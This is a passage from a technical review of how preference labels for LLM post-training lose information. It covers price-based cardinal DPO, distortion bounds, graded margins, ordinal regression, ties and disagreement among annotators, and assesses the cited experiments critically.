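Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators directly for the size of their preference. An annotator picks the better answer and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, which economists call *willingness to pay*. Prices are easier to compare than ratings because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, while a rating of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1. To put different annotators on one scale, the researchers divided each person's prices by the standard deviation of that person's prices.

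They then trained with a variant of DPO called cardinal DPO (CDPO), which minimises

$$\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) - w\big)^2$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward, as in DPO, and *w* is the price. Ordinary DPO starts by pushing equally hard on every pair and never quite stops widening the gap between the implicit rewards. CDPO's first push is proportional to the price, and it stops when the gap reaches *w*. A spelling correction with a price of 0.1 therefore soon stops influencing the model. In theory, a reward model fitted to prices for every pair would let developers find the best feasible model, provided that a dollar is worth the same to an annotator at any price.

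Five annotators, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that pricing a pair took 6–10% longer than giving it a binary label. One pair, in which a user had asked about common data structures and the losing answer was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, got a high price of 6.34. A pair of accurate explanations of the phrase "nuclear family" got a price of 0.13. Only one annotator labelled each training pair, and on a separate set of shared items the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

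Two of the checks on the prices are less informative than they look. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic spread only in repeated judgements of the *same* pair. Whitfill and Slocum's prices cover thousands of different pairs, so the sharper peak and thinner tails they found are not the evidence against the model that they take them to be. They also found that CDPO's implicit rewards predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than DPO's. CDPO trains on exactly this error, so it would have an advantage even if the prices were a poor guide to which improvements matter.

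The first of their three training experiments tests the main problem that the theorem raises. The researchers took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they preferred overall. They then mixed the two models, using either DPO or CDPO to set the weights. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published rates imply that the annotators had no preference in 12 of these, and that CDPO favored the preferred model in 32 of the other 36.

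Counting wins was therefore usually good enough, at least with three prompts. Prices helped when one large improvement outweighed two small ones. The experiment mainly shows that people's prices agree with their own overall judgements. The advantage of prices over counting wins may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded one that had given promising results.

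For the second experiment, they replaced the annotators with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a large public set of answer pairs. The labels for DPO showed only which answer scored higher, while those for CDPO also showed by how much. CDPO raised the average score 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. The CDPO labels contained the exact reward difference, which no human annotator could provide, and the evaluation used the same kind of score as the training, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what sizes could add than to a forecast.

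The third experiment used the same training recipe with the annotators' real prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

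Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. The pattern is what one would expect if CDPO favors substantive improvements over cosmetic ones. But the rates are very low compared with the 50% that a coin flip would achieve, so neither model had learned much about the annotators' preferences in general. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO's win rate was about 55% higher than DPO's, but the gain was only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost nearly all their comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment.

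The results also depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO chose the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both chose it 34% of the time, which is well below chance and hard to explain by the type of label. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting, so its advantage isn't limited to one value of β, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

The annotators stated prices but did not pay them, so the prices may not match what they would really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and paid prices did not differ greatly. Standardisation removes the error if people overstate every price by the same proportion, but not if they overstate only some prices, for example because a medical correction sounds important. Annotators might also understate the price of a correction to advice they will never need. Finally, the theorem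 concerns the developer's priorities, which may differ from those of the five people who stated the prices.

### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) also conclude in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that binary labels can't settle trade-offs between prompts, and they calculate how large the resulting loss can get. In their account, a pretrained model has already learned a fixed set of strategies for answering, which they call circuits, and post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for each prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for some of them.

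This makes post-training resemble an election. The strategies are the candidates, and each prompt is a voter who ranks them by how well they answer it. Zhao and colleagues give the developer perfect labels, as many as needed, collected on demand. Even so, the best strategy can lose. Here is a version of their example, with numbers added, for a model that has to use one strategy for three prompts:

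| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With three strategies, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The direct strategy wins with 4 points. The cautious strategy has the highest total utility but never comes first. The rankings don't record how close it came on the first two prompts or how badly the direct strategy failed on the third.

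Borda counts matter here because Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same way. Halpern and colleagues prove this for the case where every answer can have its own reward. Define an answer's Borda score as its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative *z*. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to any reward leaves it unchanged, and this happens only if the model's predicted win rates average out to the real ones:

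$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. The proof doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) established the same result for RLHF with hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the table above, the hidden context is which of the three prompts the model is answering.

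The theorem also explains the reversal in Xing's example, where the fitted rewards put the middle answer first. The best answer won 60% of the time against each of its rivals. The middle answer won 40% of the time against the best answer and 88% against the worst, which averages 64%.

A Borda winner can change when the list of candidates changes. If the model in the table had two more strategies, both slightly worse copies of the cautious one, the cautious strategy would get 9 points and the direct one 8, because the cautious strategy would beat both copies on every prompt. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Bradley–Terry rewards are sensitive to near-duplicate answers in the same way. Sampled answers often include several paraphrases of one idea, so the rewards partly depend on how many versions of each idea the developers sampled. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers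 that closely resemble many others.

### How large the loss can get

*Distortion* measures how much utility a method can lose because it uses only rankings. It is the largest ratio, across all sets of utilities that fit the labels, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's choice. The utilities in the table give a ratio of 2.6 to 2.0, or 1.3, and some other utilities with the same rankings would give a larger ratio.

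Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, the distortion from binary labels is at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. The result holds when there are far more prompts than strategies or internal representations. It holds even if the strategies' utilities add up to 1 on every prompt, so that no prompt is more important than another overall.

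To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts, each with a different favourite strategy, and the model can't tell the groups apart. Whatever the algorithm learns from the rankings, it must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose this is strategy 7, the favourite in group 7. Among the utilities that fit the rankings, the worst case for the algorithm is that strategy 7 is worth almost 1 in group 7 and every other strategy there is worth almost nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences to preserve the rankings.

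The trained model picks strategy 7 at most 10% of the time on the 10% of prompts where it matters. It therefore earns at most 0.01 from those prompts, plus 0.009 from all the others. A model that always used strategy 7 would earn 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 51. If the algorithm had favoured strategy 7, one could have chosen different utilities that fit the same rankings but penalise that choice.

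The labels in this theorem contain no noise, so it doesn't apply to annotators whose mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that such labels can be sufficient, but point out that the developer has to know how mistakes relate to utility. They show what can go wrong with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{u(A)}{u(A) + u(B)}$$

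Here the win rate depends on the ratio of the two utilities. A wins 90% of the time whether A and B are worth 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.09 and 0.01, but choosing A over B adds ten times as much utility in the first case. The votes therefore determine each prompt's utilities only up to an unknown multiplier, which affects the choice between models, unlike the unknown constant in the standard model. A developer who fits ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards to these votes will predict the win rates perfectly but recover the logarithm of each utility, and the model with the highest average logarithm need not have the highest average utility. The lower bound on distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies. This is faster than in the noiseless case because the proof no longer requires the utilities on each prompt to add up to 1.

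A few numerical judgements could remove most of this loss. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) studies elections in which the organisers know every voter's ranking and can also ask for some exact values. Zhao and colleagues cite its result that the organisers can keep distortion below a fixed constant by asking a number of questions proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. They suggest that annotators could flag especially bad answers or say how strong selected preferences are. Developers can't ask these questions about every possible prompt, so the model would still have to generalise from the ones they asked about.

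### Why annotators mark down backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think the cautious strategy in their example resembles *backtracking*, in which a model rechecks or corrects its earlier steps. Backtracking protects against errors but makes an easy solution longer. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's solutions to ten reasoning problems, and most of it corrected nothing. R1 apparently can't reliably detect when it needs to backtrack, so it backtracks almost everywhere.

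Other results suggest this caution is useful. When the researchers inserted the word "not" into a model's reasoning every 100 tokens, the accuracy of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 40% to 28%. A reasoning model of the same size, trained on R1's output, stayed at 56%. The test used only 25 problems, and the two models also differ in ways other than backtracking.

To test how preference labels would affect backtracking, Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro label which was better. With standard instructions, it preferred the direct solution, the one without backtracking, in 78% of pairs on a mathematics benchmark and 52% on LiveBench, where it preferred the backtracking solution in 41%. When asked only for the better answer, it preferred the direct solution in 94% and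 70% of pairs, respectively. Length explains only part of this preference, because Gemini still chose the direct solution 56–78% of the time when both solutions were the shortest available of their kind. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 18 mathematics pairs and 27 LiveBench pairs, and the study used no human annotators.

Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is also reasonable. Backtracking helps on problems where the direct approach fails, but the study excluded those problems. Suppose that annotators always recognise a correct answer, and that they prefer the direct solution 78% of the time when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If backtracking solves 90% of problems and the direct approach solves 75%, and their errors are independent, annotators would still prefer backtracking in only 38% of comparisons. They would prefer it in about half if it solved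 roughly 80% of problems and the direct approach solved 50%. Training on these labels could therefore steer a model away from the more accurate strategy, unless that strategy's advantage were very large.

The problem arises only if annotators see the backtracking, because labels based on the final answer alone can't directly penalise hidden reasoning. Developers can instruct annotators to ignore unnecessary checks, but as Zhao and colleagues note, developers have to know in advance that the behaviour is valuable.

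### Does post-training only choose between strategies?

The calculation of distortion treats post-training as *routing*, or matching prompts to strategies the model already has. Evidence from reasoning models partly supports this. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have continued differently, a classifier identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking, such as checking a result, and the researchers adjusted the base model's activations to produce that type of step.

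For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematical accuracy between the base and reasoning models, while steering around 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, it recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

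None of these models learned from preference labels, so it isn't clear which group preference training belongs to. Two-stage RLHF trains on the policy's own answers, as the reinforcement learning in this study did. DPO often trains on answers that stronger models wrote, so in that respect it is closer to imitation.

Reinforcement learning may also do more than routing. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews studies on both sides. In some, a base model solves as many problems as its trained version if it gets enough attempts. In others, reinforcement learning teaches a model that has learned two functions separately to apply one to the result of the other. Qu argues that the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning failed to improve those that could carry out every step of a task reliably but never produced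 a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that the name of a training method isn't enough to tell whether it creates new abilities.

Even if the model learned new strategies that made some trade-offs unnecessary, such as a method that was both quick and careful, binary labels would still not show which prompt mattered more in the trade-offs that remained. Whitfill and Slocum's proof requires only two feasible models with different strengths, regardless of how training produced them.

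The size of the loss depends more on how well the model can tell prompts apart. In the proof by Zhao and colleagues, the hard cases come from assigning prompts to groups at random, which leaves no pattern to detect. Real prompts usually offer some clues. A question about combining two medicines looks different from a request for a limerick, and a model that detects the difference can answer the first cautiously and the second directly. Binary labels are enough to teach this, since they mark the cautious answer as better for the medical question and the direct answer as better for the limerick. A model can also change strategy partway through an answer, after it detects a mistake.

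R1's unnecessary backtracking shows that models don't always make these distinctions well. But nobody knows how many strategies a language model has, or how many of the prompts it confuses need different strategies, so we can't use the square-root bound to calculate an expected loss for a real model. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the gap of 7 percentage points in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, which involved only three prompts at a time.

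## Training on graded labels and ties

Few developers collect prices, but many ask annotators to describe in words how strong their preference is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt, pick the better of two answers, and mark it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". With four grades in each direction, a label can take eight values, which a binary label reduces to two.

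The grade helps predict whether another reader would agree. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better", and 54.7% of those in the lowest grade. Meta notes that annotators also agree with each other more often when the answers differ more. One graded label therefore gives some of the information that would otherwise require several votes on the same pair.

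Developers often discard the grade anyway, as Anthropic did with the strength ratings for an early dataset. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing graded data to binary labels as the most common practice. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two grades when it trained Llama 3 and dropped every pair with a lower grade. Merging removes the difference between a large improvement and a moderate one. Dropping the weak preferences removes the evidence that some pairs of answers are nearly equal, so the network trains only on pairs with a clear winner.

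### Three changes to the binary loss

If *d* is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the ordinary loss is −log σ(d). Developers have changed this loss in three ways to include the grade.

Llama 2 subtracts a *margin* m from the difference:

$$-\log \sigma(d - m)$$

In one version, Meta set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. A stronger preference then requires a larger difference in rewards to reach the same loss.

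Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by a *weight* n instead:

$$-n \log \sigma(d)$$

One approach weights each comparison by the strength of the preference, using 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". This has roughly the same effect as showing the network the strongest preferences three times.

A *soft label* replaces the single vote with an imaginary electorate, in which a share p chose the winner:

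$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

A developer might set p to 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

The table shows each loss for a pair whose current reward difference is 1. The push is how strongly a training step widens that difference.

| Loss | "Significantly better": loss | Push | "Slightly better": loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
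| Margin (3 or 1) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Weight (3 or 1) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Soft label (0.95 or 0.75) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

For the strong preference, the soft label gives a higher loss than the binary label but a smaller gradient. That gradient reaches zero when the difference is 2.9, where the model predicts 95% agreement, whereas a single binary label always favors increasing the difference. For "slightly better", the gradient reaches zero at 1.1, so training barely changes a pair whose difference is already 1.

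The losses also give different rewards when annotators disagree. Suppose 88% of annotators choose A, 12% choose B, and all of them call their choice significantly better. The binary loss fits a reward difference of 2 between A and B. The weighted loss also gives 2, because the weight multiplies the loss for both choices equally. The weight matters only when the network has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, where it roughly sets how much each pair counts. The soft label gives about 1.7. The margin gives about 4.8, so rewards trained with a margin no longer predict how people vote.

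Wang and colleagues compared the binary, margin and weighted losses on the same data with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners. The models trained with the binary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. The weighted model did about 3 points better on difficult chat prompts and on safety, but 1.9 points worse on reasoning. Starting from a model already trained to predict ratings of individual answers raised the binary model's score to 92.7, the same gain as from adding the weights. It raised the weighted model's score to 93.7.

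### Learning where each grade begins

In each of these methods, the developer has to choose the numbers. The labels don't show whether "significantly better" should get a margin of 3 or 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the numbers from the data with *ordinal regression*, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

The model assumes that an annotator perceives the reward difference plus some random noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. *Thresholds* mark the ends of the intervals. For noise with a logistic distribution, the probability of a grade between thresholds a and b is

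$$\sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

Suppose the scale has three grades in each direction and a tie, with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that 12% of annotators will call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better. Another 20% will call the answers equal, and 18% will prefer B. Training adjusts the network and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

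For the top grade, this loss is exactly a margin loss whose margin is the highest threshold (2.13 in the example, as in the table). The two losses differ on weaker grades. With a "slightly better" label, this loss pushes the difference towards the middle of the label's interval, so it narrows a difference of 2 that a margin loss would continue to widen.

When a model learns both the rewards and the thresholds, training may never settle on a scale for them. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every label in the training data already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. In one run with the penalty, the rewards on evaluation data settled between 0 and 2 for the winners and between −1 and −2 for the losers.

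### Fewer errors and a smaller scale

Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, once with the binary loss and once with ordinal regression. On RewardBench, the binary version misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal version misranked 282. On these pairs, the wrong answer outscored the right one by an average of 3.83 in the binary version and 0.50 in the ordinal version. The researchers interpret this 87% drop as better calibration, meaning that the ordinal version makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

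Much of the fall in average error margin could come from the smaller scale of the ordinal model's rewards. The threshold penalty limits the size of those rewards, and the binary model has no comparable constraint. Dividing every reward in the binary model by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin to 0.50 without changing any rankings. The largest errors were about 20 in the binary model and 2.5 in the ordinal model, roughly five times the average in both cases, as a change of scale alone would produce. The analysis covers only the errors, so it cannot separate calibration from scale. That would require comparing each model's errors with its typical reward difference on correctly ranked pairs. A developer using these rewards for reinforcement learning could offset a difference in scale by changing β.

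The fall in the number of errors is better evidence that the grades help, because rescaling can't explain it. But the broader results are mixed. The main comparison tests ordinal regression against the margin, weighted and soft-label losses on three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, with no binary baseline. The best version of ordinal regression had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of the older losses. With Zephyr and the same data, it scored 76.8%, against 80.7% for soft labels. Each result comes from a single random seed.

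Ordinal regression predicted the grades themselves better than the other reward models did. On 448 test pairs, it chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The other models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

However, accurate grades may not matter much for ranking answers. When the researchers randomly moved every training label one grade up or down, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. A simple explanation is that RewardBench tests rankings, which depend little on the exact grade. The researchers suggest instead that the thresholds absorb systematic bias, but the random shifts had no consistent direction. Replacing a quarter of the labels with completely random ones lowered the score to 80.4%.

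### Why a graded label is less noisy

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect graded labels to help. They treat a label as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of people who would prefer the first answer. A binary label can only be 0 or 1, and a tie counts as 0.5. Their main assumption is that labels are right on average, whichever scale the annotators use.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average matches the 80% preference rate, but its variance is 0.16. On a scale with ties, annotators could give a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. If the scale also has a grade worth 0.8, every annotator could choose it, and the variance would be zero.

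All three scales lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, because the loss depends on the label only through its average. With limited data, a less noisy label gives the network less noise to memorise. Liu and colleagues prove this using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. For both reward models and DPO, the complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is, and it doesn't hold if annotators systematically exaggerate or understate their preferences.

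To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and generated labels on several scales. Accuracy on similar data barely changed, but accuracy on RewardBench did:

| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
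| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding one middle option produced most of the improvement. The simulated labels satisfied the unbiasedness assumption by construction, so human grades would probably help less.

Liu and colleagues propose defining human grades in the instructions so that they fit the theory. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The developer can then use that number as the soft label, but annotators have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

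Soft labels can help even when they carry no information about preference strength. *GRAM* (2025) uses *label smoothing*, which gives every pair the same soft label. If the winner's share is 1 − ε, the loss becomes −log σ(d) + εd, and the second term penalises large differences. The paper describes smoothing as critical to training its reward models. Some of the benefit of graded soft labels may therefore come from restraining overconfidence, so a test of whether the grades help should include a constant soft label for comparison.

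### Inferring and adjusting margins

Later methods try to avoid relying on the numbers attached to the grades. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing an annotator two preferences and asking which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

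The DPO-PoP method uses the current difference between C and D as the margin for A and B. It holds that margin fixed during the training step, because the network could otherwise lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so an annotator could say that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling mistake, which binary labels can't express.

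Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. When they had GPT-4.1 compare the strength of preferences from a sample of 5,000, the trained model beat ordinary DPO in 62.2% of comparisons judged by a larger reward model. Using the dataset's score differences as margins gave a win rate of 56.9%. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user instructions, the two approaches had win rates of 11.1% and 10.4% against a fixed set of answers, each with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Accuracy at ranking answers was almost the same as with ordinary DPO. The strength comparisons weren't labelled by people, so the study doesn't show whether annotators find them easier than grades.

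When the researchers compared every preference with two weaker ones, accuracy on the test data rose from about 71% to 80%. But accuracy did not fall when they replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, so the gain probably came from how often each pair appeared in training.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the grades but allow their reliability to vary between prompts. Their main method subtracts the margin from the difference in implicit rewards and divides the result by a scale q(x):

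$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{d - m}{q(x)}\right)$$

The scale q works like the inverse of choice sharpness. A larger q on a vague prompt makes the loss less sensitive to whether the reward difference is just above or just below the margin. To estimate q, the researchers trained five preliminary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compared each policy's reward differences on the remaining prompts with the margins. They then trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. The best version also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length.

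They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset of graded comparisons, and compared them with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. A reward model judged the answers:

| Method | Uses grades | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MixDPO | No | 48.1% |
| Fixed margins | Yes | 54.8% |
| Fixed margins, adjusted for length | Yes | 56.6% |
| SimPO | No | 58.9% |
| Margins with learned scale, adjusted for length | Yes | 65.3% |

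The uncertainty is about ±3.5 percentage points. Fixed margins alone helped the larger model a little, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained with them won only 50.6% of comparisons. SimPO, a method that adjusts for length and uses no grades or reference model, did better than fixed margins at both sizes. Grades helped most when combined with the learned scale.

It is unclear what the learned scale measures. In HelpSteer2, all but one of the 6,765 training prompts have only one distinct pair of answers, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single pair isn't enough to separate the scale from the reward difference. The network therefore has to generalise across prompts, and the scale may partly reflect errors in the preliminary policies.

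*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single choice sharpness with a probability distribution and fits it to the binary labels. This estimates how much preference strength varies across a dataset without collecting grades, but it does not grade individual pairs. Imai, Heydari and colleagues reported an improvement of 11.2 points with one small model, while in experiments by Khorasani and colleagues the method performed about as well as DPO.

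### What a tie adds

Datasets often exclude ties by design. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no option to call two valid answers equal, because they wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look closely at small differences. The researchers then averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, which they left out of training.

A forced choice can reveal real preferences even between answers that received the same helpfulness rating. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of such pairs. However, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders disagreed on 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. When graders disagree about a pair, a single binary label may depend mostly on which grader gave it.

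The simplest way to train on a tie is to count it as half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did when people compared video clips. The loss is then lowest when the two rewards are equal. If the rewards currently differ by 1, training on a tie pushes them together with a gradient of size 0.23, whereas a binary label for the higher-scoring answer would push them further apart.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, instead treats a tie as a third outcome. It adds a parameter λ of at least 1 to the Bradley–Terry model:

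$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \lambda e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - \log \lambda\big)$$

B's chance of winning has the same form with the answers swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With λ = 2, two answers with equal rewards each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A's reward is 2 higher, A wins 79% of the time, B wins 6%, and they tie 15%. When λ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

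The winning probability in the Rao–Kupper model is the same expression as in Llama 2's margin loss, with log λ as the margin. With a margin of 3 and two equally good answers, this expression gives each answer about a 5% chance of winning. The Rao–Kupper model assigns the other 90% to ties, but the margin loss has no label for them.

Liu and colleagues argue that the Rao–Kupper model is needlessly complicated for training reward models. They say that predicting a draw is useful in football, but a reward model only has to score answers, and that extending Rao–Kupper to five grades would add parameters to tune. Ordinal regression has since addressed the objection about tuning, because it handles any number of grades and learns the thresholds from the data. It is equivalent to the Rao–Kupper model when the only labels are wins, losses and ties.

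Liu and colleagues tested the value of ties by replacing different shares of 32,768 training labels with them, from 0% to 100%, and counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. Replacing a quarter of the labels raised accuracy on data similar to the training data by about 1 percentage point for both reward models, Gemma and Llama. On RewardBench, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's almost unchanged, and larger shares of ties had no consistent effect. When all the labels were ties, the reward models learned no useful ranking.

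Ties had a much greater effect on the sizes of the reward differences. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the large reward model's probabilities. A model that answered 50% for every pair would have a loss of 0.69. Without ties, Llama's loss was 1.04 and Gemma's was 6.48. Both models ranked answers well, but their losses were high because they were extremely overconfident. Replacing a quarter of the labels with ties reduced the losses to 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma.

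Even with tie labels, the final reward doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The fitted difference is zero if 100 annotators all call two answers equal, and also if 50 strongly prefer A and 50 strongly prefer B. Some of the pairs that Wang and colleagues excluded involved disagreement, such as a pair with two votes for "slightly better" in one direction and one in the other.

### The case against grades

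Grades may not be worth collecting for developers who have a lot of data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin from its loss after finding "diminishing improvements after data scaling". A larger dataset contains more pairs that resemble one another, so a network can estimate more of the differences between responses from how often annotators disagree. Grading also takes annotators additional time, which they could use to produce more binary labels. Reliable grades require even more annotation. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to between three and five annotators, then excluded the 22% of pairs whose grades averaged to zero and about another 10% whose grades were too far apart.

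Annotators may also use the same words differently. Before any filtering, agreement on the HelpSteer2 grades was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who agree on which answer is better can still give inconsistent scores. If one annotator calls most differences "much better" and another calls them "slightly better", the weighted loss gives the first annotator three times as much influence. Learned thresholds don't solve this problem if the same thresholds are used for all annotators.

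Khorasani and colleagues checked whether some annotators' grades predicted another annotator's choice, using pairs in HelpSteer3 where all the other annotators preferred the same answer. When the others' average grade was low, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was in the middle or high range, the remaining annotator always agreed. A stronger grade therefore carries information about agreement. But these votes can't show that "much better" reflects a larger difference than "better", or that the steps between grades are equal, as they are when grades are converted to margins of 1, 2 and 3.

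Even a consistent grade may measure certainty instead of importance. Annotators who give willingness-to-pay labels judge importance directly, while those who use a scale of words have to decide what "significantly" means. Meta's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", explicitly combines importance and certainty. Annotators can choose it when they see almost no difference between two answers, or when they see a large difference but can't tell which answer is right.

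## Pooling labels from people who disagree

A preference dataset usually mixes labels from many people, and the standard method fits one reward to all the labels. Pooling averages out people's mistakes if they all want the same thing, but if they want different things, the fitted reward describes a mixture of preferences that may not match anyone's.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about back pain with a joke (answer A) or without one (answer B). For 60% of users, the joke makes the answer better by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% are in too much pain to find it funny, and for them A is worse by 0.9. Giving everyone A instead of B changes average utility by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30. If the annotators resemble the users and nearly always choose the answer they prefer, A still wins 60% of the labels. The fitted reward is 0.41 higher for A, and training makes the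 model tell the joke more often.

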